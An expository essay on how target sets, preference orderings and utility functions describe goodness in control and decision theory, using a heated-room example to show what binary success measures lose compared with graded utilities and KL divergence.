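# Binary and graded goodness in models of optimisation and control

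## What are a target set, a preference ordering and a utility function?

Control theory, decision theory and the theory of agents all study systems that push the world towards some conditions and away from others. A thermostat holds a room near a chosen temperature, an autopilot holds a heading, and a chess program steers the game towards winning positions. To say how well such a system performs, or how strongly it steers, one first has to specify which conditions are good. One can divide conditions into acceptable ones and failures, rank them from worst to best, or assign each a number that represents the size of an improvement as well as its direction.

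All three descriptions are common. A planning problem in computer science usually has a goal that the final condition either meets or fails. Much of consumer theory in economics uses only preference orderings, while the theory of choice under risk requires numerical utilities. The descriptions contain different amounts of information, and a theorem about control that holds for one may not hold for another.

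### States and the systems that move between them

A *state* is a complete description of a system at one moment, at whatever level of detail the model uses. A rocket's state might include its position, velocity and remaining fuel. This text's running example is a room whose state is its temperature, which can take eight whole-number values from 16 to 23 °C.

A model also needs a rule for which state follows which. If the rule is deterministic, each state has exactly one successor, so every starting point leads to a single path, or trajectory. The rule can also be random. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) uses a finite list of states and, for each pair, a transition probability, which is the chance that a system now in the first state goes next to the second. Mathematicians call this a Markov process. The *controller* is the part of the system meant to influence the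 rest, such as the thermostat and heater in a heated room. Replacing one controller with another changes the transition probabilities.

In all three descriptions, the goodness of a state depends on the state itself, not on what it is likely to lead to. A room at 16 °C with the heater just switched on is no better than a room at 16 °C with no heater, although the first will soon be warmer. One can calculate separately how promising a state is, but only after judging how good the states themselves are.

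### Orderings, and target sets as the shortest of them

A *state ordering* ranks all states from worse to better. Any two states must be comparable, and the comparisons must be transitive, so if 19 °C is better than 18 °C and 20 °C is better than 19 °C, then 20 °C is better than 18 °C. *Order-theoretic optimization*, a wiki entry that bases a general definition of optimisation on this structure, describes comparability as the ability to say which of any two different elements is "greater". Read literally, that excludes ties, but the orderings here allow them, and states that tie form a single level. Comparability is harder to give up, because if two states had no ranking between them, nobody could decide whether a move from one to the other was progress.

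Economists call a ranking a *preference ordering* when it belongs to an agent, but an ordering doesn't need an agent. A ball rolling into a valley keeps moving to positions that rank higher under the ordering "lower is better". *Order-theoretic optimization* warns against inferring from such a case that the system contains anyone for whom lower is better.

The ideal temperature for the room is 21 °C, and the ordering ranks temperatures by how close they are to it. That gives six levels: 21 at the top, then 20 and 22 together, then 19 and 23 together, then 18, 17 and 16 each alone.

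A *target set* is the set of states that count as good, here {20, 21, 22}. It divides all states into two groups, those in the set and those outside it, with no distinctions within either group. This division, the *good-or-not partition*, is also an ordering with exactly two levels. State y is at least as good as state x unless x is in the target set and y is outside it. Any two states are comparable because this exception cannot hold in both directions. The ordering is also transitive. Suppose y is at least as good as x, and z is at least as good as y. If x is in the target set, then y and therefore z must be too, which makes z at least as good as x. If x is outside the target set, every state is at least as good as x. Conversely, the top level of any two-level ordering is a target set.

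An ordering with more than two levels can be cut into good and bad at several places, one fewer than it has levels. The room's ordering has five cuts. The strictest counts only 21 °C as good, the next counts {20, 21, 22}, and the loosest counts everything except 16 °C. Eight states have 254 possible target sets, excluding the empty set and the full set, and only five of them fit this ordering. The set {16, 21} does not fit because it includes the worst temperature but leaves out 20 °C, which ranks higher.

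### Two meanings of a utility number

Suppose we give each state a number, with higher numbers for better states. If we know only the ordering, any numbers that preserve it are valid. Three levels could have the values 0, 1 and 2, or 0, 1 and 100, or −7, 3 and 3.1. Applying any strictly increasing function to one valid assignment gives another. Economists call such numbers ordinal utilities, and they contain no information beyond the ranking.

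The numbers mean more once the agent has to choose between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that if an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy four conditions, there is a *utility function* whose expected value (the average over outcomes, weighted by probability) ranks the gambles exactly as the agent does. The agent must be able to compare any two gambles, and the comparisons must be transitive. If the agent ranks one outcome between two others, there must be some odds at which it is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble on the other two. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, must not reverse the agent's preference between them.

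The condition about odds also gives a way to measure utilities. If the worst temperature, 16 °C, is assigned the value 0 and the best, 21 °C, the value 1, then the utility of 19 °C on this scale is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between 19 °C for certain and a gamble that yields 21 °C with probability p and 16 °C otherwise. The utility function for the room is minus the squared distance from 21, which gives −25 at 16 °C, −4 at 19 °C and 0 at 21 °C, so −4 = −25(1 − p) and p = 0.84. If the utility were minus the plain distance, p would be 0.6.

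Both of those functions rank the eight temperatures identically, so they always agree on a choice between two certain temperatures, but they can disagree when one option is a gamble. For example, an agent might choose between 19 °C for certain and an even chance of 21 °C or 18 °C. With squared distance, the certain option has a utility of −4 and the gamble has an expected utility of −4.5, so the agent prefers the certain option. With plain distance, the values are −2 and −1.5, so it prefers the gamble.

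Once the best and worst states have been assigned values, the agent's preferences among gambles determine the values of all the other states. The two starting values are arbitrary, and they set the scale and the zero point. If u is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, then so is au + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function represents the same preferences among gambles. Celsius and Fahrenheit readings are related in the same way. Arbital's *Utility function*, an explanatory article, uses ice cream as an example. Suppose an agent assigns 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. It then prefers vanilla for certain, at 5, to an even chance of chocolate or nothing, at 4, and prefers a 70 per cent chance of chocolate, at 5.6, to both. Doubling all the numbers or adding 5 to each leaves every choice unchanged. The only information in the three numbers is that the step from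 vanilla to chocolate is 60 per cent as large as the step from nothing to vanilla.

So the minus signs in the room's utilities and the zero at 21 °C have no significance, but the ratios between differences in utility do. Going from 19 to 20 °C is worth three times as much as going from 20 to 21 °C. A measure of steering would need ratios like these to credit a large improvement more than a small one.

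| Temperature (°C) | Distance from 21 | Level (1 is best) | Utility | In target set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 6 | −25 | no |
| 17 | 4 | 5 | −16 | no |
| 18 | 3 | 4 | −9 | no |
| 19 | 2 | 3 | −4 | no |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | −1 | yes |
| 21 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 22 | 1 | 2 | −1 | yes |
| 23 | 2 | 3 | −4 | no |

With only two levels of goodness, ordinal and cardinal utility are equivalent. An increasing function applied to two numbers only shifts and rescales them, so we can always assign 1 to states in the target set and 0 to the others. Expected utility is then the probability of landing in the target set. With three or more levels, an ordering doesn't determine the relative sizes of the gaps between them.

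### The room with and without a controller

It is easy to recognise a trajectory that climbs an ordering, but harder to tell whether it climbs more strongly than another. *Order-theoretic optimization* notes that this comparison would typically need more structure, such as a probability measure or even a utility function. The proposed measures get most of this structure from two probability distributions over the states.

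The *baseline distribution* gives the probabilities of the states if the controller were absent or did nothing. In the room the baseline is uniform, so each of the eight temperatures has probability 1/8 without a heater. This baseline is a stipulation, but in a real case somebody has to choose one, and "absent" and "did nothing" can give different baselines. An aircraft built without an autopilot presumably has a pilot flying it, while an aircraft with an idle autopilot may have nobody at the controls. The *achieved distribution* gives the probabilities of the states when the controller is operating.

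We will compare four controllers. Controller A always brings the room to 21 °C, the ideal temperature. B brings it to 20 or 22 °C with equal chance, and both are in the target set but not ideal. C always brings it to 19 °C, one degree short of the target set. D is as reliable as A, but always brings the room to 16 °C, the worst possible state.

| | Achieved distribution | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
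| Controller A | 21 °C for certain | 0 |
| Controller B | 20 or 22 °C, probability 1/2 each | −1 |
| Controller C | 19 °C for certain | −4 |
| Controller D | 16 °C for certain | −25 |
| Baseline (no heater) | all eight temperatures, probability 1/8 each | −7.5 |

The baseline figure is the sum of the eight utilities, −60, divided by 8.

The ordering alone puts the four controllers in the sequence A, B, C, D, because B's two outcomes tie and so B behaves like a certain outcome, but it can't place the baseline. An unheated room is sometimes better than C's 19 °C and sometimes worse, so which of the two an agent should prefer depends on the sizes of the steps between levels. Squared distance gives C −4 and the baseline −7.5, so the agent should prefer C. If the utilities, from the best level down, are instead 10, 9, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the ranking of the temperatures stays the same, but the baseline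 averages about 4.6 and C gets 3. The agent would then do better to leave the heater off.

### Bits, entropy and KL divergence

The remaining definitions involve only probability. A *bit* is the unit of improbability. An event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so an event of probability 1 in 2^k carries k bits. Under the baseline, the room has probability 1/2 of being at 19 °C or colder, so that event carries 1 bit. Any single temperature carries 3 bits, and any event of three temperatures carries log₂(8/3), or about 1.42 bits.

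Shannon credited the word "bit" to J. W. Tukey and gave the example of a relay, a switch with two stable positions, which stores one bit. He also noted that when all possibilities are equally likely, any monotonic function of their number could serve as a measure of information. There is the same freedom in choosing a utility function to represent an ordering. Shannon chose the logarithm largely for practical reasons. Adding one relay doubles the number of possible positions, and an engineer would like to count that as one more unit.

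*Entropy* is the average number of bits that the outcome of a distribution carries, with each outcome weighted by its own probability:

H = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)).

For the baseline this is 8 × 1/8 × 3 = 3 bits. Entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain, and for n outcomes it reaches its maximum, log₂ n, when all are equally likely. Shannon proved that, apart from a change of unit, only this formula meets three requirements: it varies continuously with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely outcomes, and adds up correctly when a choice is split into successive stages. In the room, for example, finding out whether the temperature is below 20 °C gives 1 bit, and finding out which of the four remaining temperatures it is gives 2 more. Shannon wrote, however, that the theory did not need this proof and that the real justification of such definitions would lie in their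 implications.

*KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution lies from another. For an achieved distribution P and a baseline Q it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x)).

Suppose someone leaves a window open, and the room is now equally likely to be at 16, 17, 18 or 19 °C. Its divergence from the baseline is 4 × 1/4 × log₂((1/4)/(1/8)) = 1 bit. This can be read as the average extra surprise caused by wrong expectations, since each temperature carries 3 bits of surprise for someone who still believes in the baseline and 2 bits for someone who knows about the window. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is not an ordinary distance, because the order of the distributions matters. The divergence from the open-window distribution to the baseline is infinite, because the baseline gives positive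 probability to temperatures that the open window rules out.

With a uniform baseline, the divergence equals the maximum entropy minus the entropy of the new distribution, here 3 − 2 = 1. With an uneven baseline, the divergence also depends on which states become more likely. A distribution concentrated on states that were already likely diverges less than one with the same entropy concentrated on rare states.

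Shannon treated the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem, and neither of these formulas accounts for how good the states are. If the window is closed and a jammed radiator leaves the room equally likely to be at 20, 21, 22 or 23 °C, the entropy is again 2 bits and the divergence from the baseline is again 1 bit. But expected utility rises from −13.5 with the open window to −1.5 with the jammed radiator.

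## What does a good-or-not partition leave out?

In the heated room, controllers A and B put the temperature in the target set {20, 21, 22} every time, while C and D miss it every time. No one can tell from a record of only hits and misses that A does better than B, or that C stops one degree short of the target set while D leaves the room as cold as it can get. No way of scoring the hits and misses can recover these differences, and the proof takes a few lines.

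### Scores that depend only on membership

If a score depends on an outcome x only through whether x belongs to the target set T, it has the form s(x) = f(m(x)), where m(x) is 1 if x is in T and 0 if it is not, and f can be any function. Every outcome in T then has the score f(1), and every other outcome has the score f(0), so the score has at most two values.

The proof works however complex the rule f is. The rule can depend on the number of states or the whole baseline distribution, because neither changes when one good outcome replaces another.

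The same reasoning applies to controllers whose outcomes vary. If a score depends only on whether outcomes are in T, it must be a function of the *success rate* p, the total probability that the achieved distribution gives to T. Controllers with the same success rate therefore get the same score, as A and B do with p = 1 and C and D do with p = 0.

A good-or-not partition can discard larger differences than it keeps. On the room's utility scale, B is 3 units better than C, and C is 21 units better than D. A membership score can reflect the gap of 3 but not the gap of 21. On the scale from 0 at 16 °C to 1 at 21 °C, B gets 0.96 and C gets 0.84, while their success rates are 1 and 0.

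The same problem arises in medicine when doctors turn a measurement such as blood pressure into a label such as "hypertensive". Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, object that this treats patients just on either side of the cutpoint as very different when they are very similar, and that it can hide a lot of variation within each group. Likewise, the partition of room temperatures separates 19 °C from 20 °C but groups it with 16 °C.

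Altman and Royston also report that splitting a variable at its median reduces a study's power to detect a relation by as much as throwing away a third of the data would. In a model of patients with a liver disease, keeping bilirubin, a blood measurement, continuous explained 31 per cent more of the variability than splitting it at the median. These figures concern estimating relations from samples, so they don't carry over to scores for controllers. But they come from the same kind of grouping, and Altman and Royston add that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups. A description of the room might therefore need only a few levels to avoid the worst of the problem.

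### What a baseline and a success rate add

The partition alone contains no information about strength. The target set {20, 21, 22} is the same for a house in the tropics, where an unheated room might be in the set 90 per cent of the time, and for an Arctic cabin that reaches it one day in a thousand. A hit carries 0.15 bits in the house and about 10 bits in the cabin. Counting 3 good states out of 8 still relies on a baseline, because it treats all the states as equally likely.

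With the room's uniform baseline, the target set has probability q = 3/8, so hitting it carries log₂(8/3), or 1.415 bits. This number describes the task and is the same for every controller. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a measure based on the baseline probability of doing at least as well as the actual outcome. With only two levels of goodness, it gives 1.415 bits for any hit and 0 for any miss.

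A good-or-not partition limits the score for reaching a good outcome, however much the controller does. One reader's comment on Yudkowsky's essay describes an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not come up heads on its next flip. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere (a structure that collects most of a star's energy) to power its checks that the coin is really gone. It still scores slightly less than 1 bit, because the coin would have failed to come up heads about half the time anyway.

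The success rate adds information about the controller, but a single run gives only one yes or no, so estimating the rate takes repeated runs or a good model. Another comment on the essay imagines a puzzle solver that reaches the best state in one run out of three. Laplace's rule, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives an estimated success rate of 2/5. The true rate could still be 0.9999, though such a solver would be very unlikely to fail two runs out of three.

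To combine the two numbers, one can calculate the KL divergence between a hit-or-miss outcome with success rate p and one with the baseline rate q:

d(p‖q) = p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

With q = 3/8, a success rate of 3/8 gives 0 bits, because the controller hits the target no more often than an unheated room would. A rate of 3/4 gives 0.420 bits, 0.9 gives 0.872, and certain success gives the maximum of 1.415.

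A success rate of 0 gives 0.678 bits, about as much as a success rate of 84.5 per cent, because missing every time also differs from the baseline. One therefore has to check separately whether the success rate p is above or below the baseline rate q. Reporting just p and q is often clearer.

### Why grouping never raises the divergence

The divergence between success rates can't exceed the divergence between the full distributions they come from. This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, which holds for a partition into any number of groups. Mendez (2014) proves it in the lecture notes *Information Theory with Applications* by applying the log-sum inequality within each group. With two groups, we can also calculate exactly how much divergence the grouping discards.

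Let P be the achieved distribution and Q the baseline. Write P_T for the probabilities that P gives to the good states, rescaled so that they add up to 1, and P_F for the same thing with the failures. Define Q_T and Q_F in the same way. For a good state x, P(x) = p·P_T(x) and Q(x) = q·Q_T(x), so

log₂(P(x)/Q(x)) = log₂(p/q) + log₂(P_T(x)/Q_T(x)).

The failures obey the same equation with 1 − p and 1 − q in place of p and q. Averaging over all outcomes gives

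D(P‖Q) = d(p‖q) + p·D(P_T‖Q_T) + (1 − p)·D(P_F‖Q_F).

If p is 0 or 1, one of the last two terms has zero weight and drops out. KL divergence is never negative, so neither term is negative, and D(P‖Q) is at least d(p‖q).

| | Success rate | Divergence between success rates (bits) | Divergence between full distributions (bits) | Discarded by grouping (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 1 | 1.415 | 3 | 1.585 |
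| Controller B | 1 | 1.415 | 2 | 0.585 |
| Controller C | 0 | 0.678 | 3 | 2.322 |
| Controller D | 0 | 0.678 | 3 | 2.322 |

Grouping loses no information if the controller changes only the total probabilities of the good and bad groups, not the relative probabilities of the states within each group. A heater that brought the room to 20, 21 or 22 °C with equal probability would have a divergence of 1.415 bits by either calculation.

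The discarded bits are lost evidence. Mendez shows that when an observer must decide which of two distributions produced a long series of independent outcomes, the evidence per outcome, measured by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, approaches the divergence. Suppose someone wants to know whether controller A is running or the room is unheated. After ten days of A, a record of temperatures favours A by about a billion to 1, compared with about 18,000 to 1 for a record of hits. Mendez describes grouping as making the two random variables "look more alike".

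The full divergence still takes no account of goodness, though: A, C and D all have 3 bits.

### How the verdict depends on the line

Each of the five target sets that fit the room's ordering gives a different account of the same four controllers.

| Target set (°C) | Baseline probability | Bits for a hit | Controllers that always succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 1/8 | 3 | A |
| 20 to 22 | 3/8 | 1.415 | A, B |
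| 19 to 23 | 5/8 | 0.678 | A, B, C |
| 18 to 23 | 6/8 | 0.415 | A, B, C |
| 17 to 23 | 7/8 | 0.193 | A, B, C |

If only 21 °C counts as good, A succeeds with 3 bits, and B fails as completely as D. If temperatures within one degree of 21 °C also count, B ties with A. With a tolerance of two degrees, C ties with them too, and all three score 0.678 bits. The controllers behave the same way in every case. A looser target makes success easier but worth fewer bits, so whether one controller looks stronger than, weaker than or equal to another can depend on the tolerance.

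Altman and Royston mention one agreed cutpoint, the convention that a body mass index above 25 counts as overweight. Where no convention exists, medical researchers often use the median of their own sample, so cutpoints differ between studies and the results are hard to compare. Two engineers who test the same heater, one with a tolerance of one degree and the other with a tolerance of two, will have the same difficulty if they report only whether the temperature was within tolerance.

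Altman and Royston condemn outright the practice of trying several cutpoints and keeping the one with the most convincing result, which runs a high risk of a spurious finding. Someone measuring steering can go further and choose a target set to fit wherever the system ended up. With {19} as the target set, C is a perfect controller with 3 bits, and so is D with {16}. *Defining optimization*, an entry in the same wiki as *Order-theoretic optimization*, includes among its difficult cases that one could argue any system was optimising for exactly what it did. The entry doesn't regard this as a serious threat to a definition, but says that a good definition has to clarify it.

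Fixing an ordering in advance rules out {19} and {16} as target sets, but it does not set the tolerance. For A, the five permitted target sets still give values from 0.193 to 3 bits, so the tolerance also has to be chosen before anyone looks at the results.

### Five things that "strongly steered" can mean

*Defining optimization* says that agent foundations has no accepted formal definition of an optimising system. It lists the system's target, strength and robustness as separate things one might hope to calculate. In ordinary use, saying that something steers strongly can mean at least five different things, and a partition preserves some of them better than others.

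A good-or-not partition leaves out everything about the quality of an outcome except which side of the line it is on. This makes it especially unsuitable for a goal that can always be pursued further. If a runner wants to go faster and faster, there is no set of states in which she has achieved her goal. If we draw a line for her at 15 km/h, her progress beyond that speed no longer counts.

Given a baseline, a good-or-not partition lets us measure the improbability of the target set as a whole, but not of better and worse outcomes within it. A's temperature has a baseline probability of 1/8, but under the partition A gets credit only for reaching a set with probability 3/8. Improbability also doesn't measure effort. Toby, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, compares two tasks that each require an output of 10 million binary digits. In one, no two neighbouring digits may differ, so only all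 zeros and all ones qualify, and a success carries 9,999,999 bits. In the other, the output must be a nice-sounding song when played as an MP3 file. Many more outputs qualify, so a success carries fewer bits, yet composing a song seems much harder than printing zeros. Yudkowsky replied that the zeros look easy only to someone who can see the short program that prints them. Anyone trying outputs at random, without knowing how the test works, would find that task harder.

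A partition records reliability best, since the success rate is how often the controller reaches the target set. It leaves out how bad the failures are. Suppose two heaters both reach 21 °C on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth day one leaves the room at 19 °C and the other at 16 °C. Both have a success rate of 0.9 and a divergence of 0.872 bits, but their expected utilities are −0.4 and −2.5.

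Measuring resistance to disturbance requires knowing which disturbances count and what happens after each, and neither the partition nor the two distributions contain this information. If someone opens a window and closes it again, recording every minute whether the room's temperature is in the target set will show whether it returns and how long it was away. The record won't show whether the temperature fell to 19 °C or to 16 °C. It also won't reveal that a heater is slowly failing until the temperature leaves the target set.

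A bottle cap shows that resistance is different from improbability and reliability. *Defining optimization* points out that a cap on a bottle of water greatly reduces the number of places the water can go, but we would not normally call the cap an optimiser. If the target set is "all the water is in the bottle" and the baseline is a rolling, uncapped bottle, the cap makes an improbable condition almost certain. But it does nothing to put back any water that gets out, whereas a thermostat will reheat a room after someone lets the cold in.

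Speed is partly recoverable too. Another comment on Yudkowsky's essay notes that conventional ways of rating optimisation processes include the time they take to find a solution and the solution's cost. A minute-by-minute record of hits and misses shows when a process reaches its target, but not how much progress it made before then. Suppose one heater warms a room from 16 °C by a degree a minute, reaching 20 °C after four minutes. Another leaves its room at 16 °C for more than three minutes, then heats it to 20 °C by the end of the fourth. With readings every minute from the start, both records show four misses followed by a hit. If the readings stop after three minutes, both records show only misses, although one room is at 19 °C and the other is still at 16 °C.

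### A goal with almost nothing in between

For some goals, the partition loses very little. If a rocket has to bring rock samples back from another planet, for example, states in which the samples are safely on Earth rank high, and almost all others rank equally low. The main exception is a landing that only some of the samples survive.

Suppose a full return has utility 1, a total loss 0 and a partial return something in between, and the target set contains only full returns. Expected utility is then the success rate plus the contribution of partial returns, so the partition loses at most the probability of a partial return. If a full return has a probability of 90 per cent and a partial return 1 per cent, expected utility lies between 0.90 and 0.91. By contrast, controller C in the heated room has a utility of 0.84 on the same scale from 0 to 1, but a success rate of 0.

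The partition also ignores where on Earth the capsule lands. This may discard a lot of KL divergence, since the landing places of a capsule that always comes down in the same field are much less spread out than those of one that could land anywhere. But if every safe landing place is equally good, the discarded bits are irrelevant to how well the rocket has done its job.

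## Can yes-or-no targets express graded preferences after all?

A single fixed target set can give only two scores, but we can keep yes-or-no goals and use more than one set. If we test a controller against a series of targets from lax to strict, or against a target drawn at random, its hits and misses can represent all the grades of an ordering or a utility function.

### One target set for each level

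The five target sets that fit the room's ordering, from {21} up to 17 to 23 °C, are *nested*, meaning that each contains all the stricter ones. We can recover the ordering by counting how many sets contain each temperature. The count is five for 21 °C, four for 20 and 22, three for 19 and 23, two for 18, one for 17 and none for 16, matching the original six levels.

The same method works for any ordering with finitely many levels. For each level except the lowest, take the set of states at that level or above. If y is at least as good as x, then y belongs to every set that contains x. If y is worse than x, the set for x's level contains x but not y. The sets therefore determine the ordering. This works only because the sets are nested. With the sets {16, 21} and {20, 21, 22}, for example, 16 °C and 20 °C each belong to a set that excludes the other, so membership doesn't rank them.

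A controller has a success rate for each set in the family, and together these rates show how often it reaches each level. They also settle some comparisons between controllers. Castagnoli and Li Calzi (1996), in *Expected Utility Without Utility*, use a standard result about what economists call stochastic dominance. Applied here, it means that one controller has at least as much expected utility as another under every utility function that fits the ordering if and only if its success rate is at least as high for every set in the family. On all five of the room's sets, A succeeds at least as often as B, B at least as often as C, and C at least as often as D. But C succeeds more often than the unheated room on the three laxer sets and less often on the two stricter ones, which is why the ordering alone could not place the baseline.

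### A threshold drawn at random

To compare C with the baseline, we need to know how much each target set matters. Castagnoli and Li Calzi get this from a probability distribution over thresholds. They start from a bounded utility function and rescale it to run from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best. They then read the rescaled utility U(x) as the probability that state x is at least as good as a randomly drawn threshold T. If the threshold is independent of the outcome X, expected utility becomes a success rate:

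Σ P(x) U(x) = Σ P(x) Pr(x meets T) = Pr(X meets T).

In the room, the utility is 0.36 at 17 °C, 0.64 at 18 °C, 0.84 at 19 °C and 0.96 at 20 °C. The probability of drawing each threshold is the difference between that utility level and the one below it. The laxest target, 17 to 23 °C, therefore has probability 0.36, and the strictest, 21 °C alone, has probability 0.04.

Controller A meets every target, so its score is 1. B misses only the strictest and scores 0.96. C meets the three laxest and scores 0.36 + 0.28 + 0.20 = 0.84, while D meets none and scores 0. The unheated room meets each target with its baseline probability, and the weighted average of those probabilities is 0.70.

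Other utility functions for the same ordering put different probabilities on the same five sets. The table includes the plain-distance utility and the utilities 10, 9, 3, 2, 1 and 0, under which the agent did better by leaving heater C off.

| Target set (°C) | Success rate of C | Success rate of baseline | Probability of target, squared distance | Probability of target, plain distance | Probability of target, utilities 10, 9, 3, 2, 1, 0 |
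|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 to 23 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 18 to 23 | 1 | 6/8 | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 19 to 23 | 1 | 5/8 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 20 to 22 | 0 | 3/8 | 0.12 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 21 | 0 | 1/8 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Overall score of C** | | | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| **Overall score of baseline** | | | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

C loses to the baseline in the last column because the target is usually {20, 21, 22}, which C always misses.

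Random thresholds can also explain caution about gambles. With squared distance, the agent preferred 19 °C for certain to an even chance of 21 or 18 °C. An outcome of 21 °C meets two targets that 19 °C misses, with a total probability of 0.16, while 18 °C misses one target that 19 °C meets, with a probability of 0.20. The possible loss is larger than the possible gain, so the agent declines the gamble. With plain distance, the possible gain is 0.4 and the possible loss is 0.2, so the agent accepts. Castagnoli and Li Calzi describe a risk-averse agent as one with a pessimistic benchmark, for whom low thresholds are the most likely.

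### Where the grades have gone

*Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions* (Bordley and LiCalzi, 2000) extends the result to Leonard Savage's theory of choice, in which agents supply their own probabilities as well as utilities. Any agent who satisfies Savage's axioms acts as if it were maximising the probability of meeting an uncertain target. *A Language for the Construction of Preferences under Uncertainty* (LiCalzi, 1998) gives a short argument that choices can't reveal whether an agent is maximising expected utility or the probability of meeting a target. Both procedures rank gambles by a weighted average Σ W(x)P(x), where W is bounded and increases with goodness. The ranking is the same whether W(x) is called the utility of x or the probability that x meets the target.

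Random yes-or-no targets can therefore express graded preferences, but the grades are still there, in the probabilities of the targets. Once we fix the room's worst and best utilities at 0 and 1, we still have to choose values for four intermediate levels. A distribution over the five target sets also requires four choices, because its five probabilities must add up to 1. Someone who switches from utilities to random targets has to make the same number of judgements, but now about how likely each threshold is.

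The score also has to include the distribution. If an engineer draws one threshold and keeps it for every test, the score just divides outcomes into good and not good. Only the target {21} separates A from B, so the engineer has a 96 per cent chance of never seeing a difference between them. If the engineer draws a new threshold for every test, B misses about once in 25 tests and A never does.

The meaning of the thresholds is less clear. Castagnoli and Li Calzi suggest that the random threshold could be what the agent expects from declining to choose, a minimum it doesn't know exactly, or a standard of what it can fairly expect. None of the three completely convinces them, but they find all three more illuminating than the usual account of cardinal utility.

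Bordley and LiCalzi make a practical case for targets. A government contractor often has exact specifications to meet, but a commercial firm usually has to guess what its customers require. Its managers may find it easier to discuss the chance that a product meets those requirements than to assign it a utility. Targets can also be used to combine several people's preferences. Suppose two people share the room and have independent thresholds, both distributed as in the squared-distance column. A temperature of 19 °C satisfies both of them with probability 0.84², or about 0.71, and at least one of them with probability 0.97. Bordley and LiCalzi propose both calculations as possible utility functions for a group.

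Translating utilities into thresholds requires a bounded utility function. If the runner who always wants to go faster can't exceed 45 km/h, and every extra km/h is worth the same to her, we can spread her threshold evenly between 0 and 45. We can't do this if her speed has no upper limit, because no probability distribution spreads evenly over all speeds. Castagnoli and Li Calzi reply that any realistic set of outcomes is bounded, and that an unbounded utility function gives some gambles an infinite expected value.

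Random targets can also express preferences that no utility function over the same states can. Suppose two heaters each bring the room to 21 °C on half of all days and to 19 °C on the rest. The occupant is ill half the time, and needs 20 to 22 °C when she is ill but accepts 19 to 23 °C when she is well. The first heater reaches 21 °C on the days she is ill and always meets her target, while the second reaches it only when she is well and meets her target half the time. Every utility function over temperature gives the two heaters the same score, because they produce the same distribution of temperatures. The independence assumption fails here because her target range changes along with the temperature. Bordley and LiCalzi discuss the same difficulty for investors, whose target for a return in money depends on inflation. An ordinary utility function can represent these preferences only if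 the state also includes the occupant's health or, for investors, the rate of inflation.

### A yes-or-no variable for optimality

Researchers in machine learning use a similar device to turn control into a problem of probabilistic inference. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives each time step a binary variable that is 1 if the step is "optimal" and 0 otherwise. The probability of a 1 is exp(r), where r is the *reward*, a number for how good the current state and action are. Rewards must be zero or negative, because a probability can't exceed 1, but one can ensure this by subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them. One then assumes that the variable was 1 at every step and infers which actions the agent probably took. Because multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, the inferred probability of each possible course of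 events is proportional to its ordinary probability times the exponential of its total reward.

Suppose a thermostat has eight settings, one for each temperature, and we initially consider them equally likely. With the room's utility as the reward, the variable equals 1 with probability 1 at 21 °C, 0.37 at 20 or 22 °C, and 0.018 at 19 or 23 °C. If we observe a 1, the inferred probability is 56 per cent for the 21 °C setting, 21 per cent each for 20 and 22 °C, and 1 per cent each for 19 and 23 °C. The yes-or-no observation produces graded behaviour only because its probability, the exponential of the reward, is already graded.

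This behaviour depends on the scale of the reward, unlike choices based on a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. Multiplying the reward by 10 raises the probability of the 21 °C setting to 99.99 per cent, while dividing it by 10 lowers the probability to 21 per cent. Levine explains that the method maximises expected reward plus entropy, and the scale sets the balance between the two.

Chance can also distort the inference. Suppose one setting gives 19 °C for certain and another gives 21 or 18 °C with equal probability. The chance of a 1 is 0.018 for the certain setting and 0.50 for the gamble, so the inference favours the gamble by 27 to 1, although its expected utility is lower. Assuming that all went well raises the probability of good luck as well as good actions, and Levine warns that this makes the method favour risky actions. He fixes this by holding the probabilities of chance events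 constant and inferring only the actions. In this example, the certain setting then has a probability of 62 per cent.

The risk-seeking also follows from the threshold interpretation. Since exp(r) increases with goodness, its values can also be read as a random threshold, but a much stricter one than before. The target is {21} with probability 0.63 and {20, 21, 22} with probability 0.35, so 18 °C is barely worse than 19 °C because both nearly always miss the target.

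Levine shows that the binary variable is optional, since multiplying by exp(r) directly gives identical results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) presents this version as an alternative that also avoids the limit on positive rewards. So the reward alone expresses the preferences. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) raises the deeper objection that exp(r) isn't a valid probability that an action is optimal, and that agents that treat it as one can perform poorly in simple problems that require a lot of exploration. In the thermostat example, someone who knows all eight utilities knows that 20 °C is not the best setting, yet the formula gives it a 37 per cent chance of being "optimal".

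### Tasks as sets of acceptable policies

A yes-or-no target can also be a set of ways to behave. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) start with a set of acceptable *policies*, where a policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state. They also consider orderings of policies and of trajectories. Their motive is close to the concern about partitions. In a grid with a goal square and a fire, the task "reach the goal as quickly as possible" does not distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the start. A set of acceptable policies still only divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable, while both kinds of ordering can also distinguish bad behaviour from worse.

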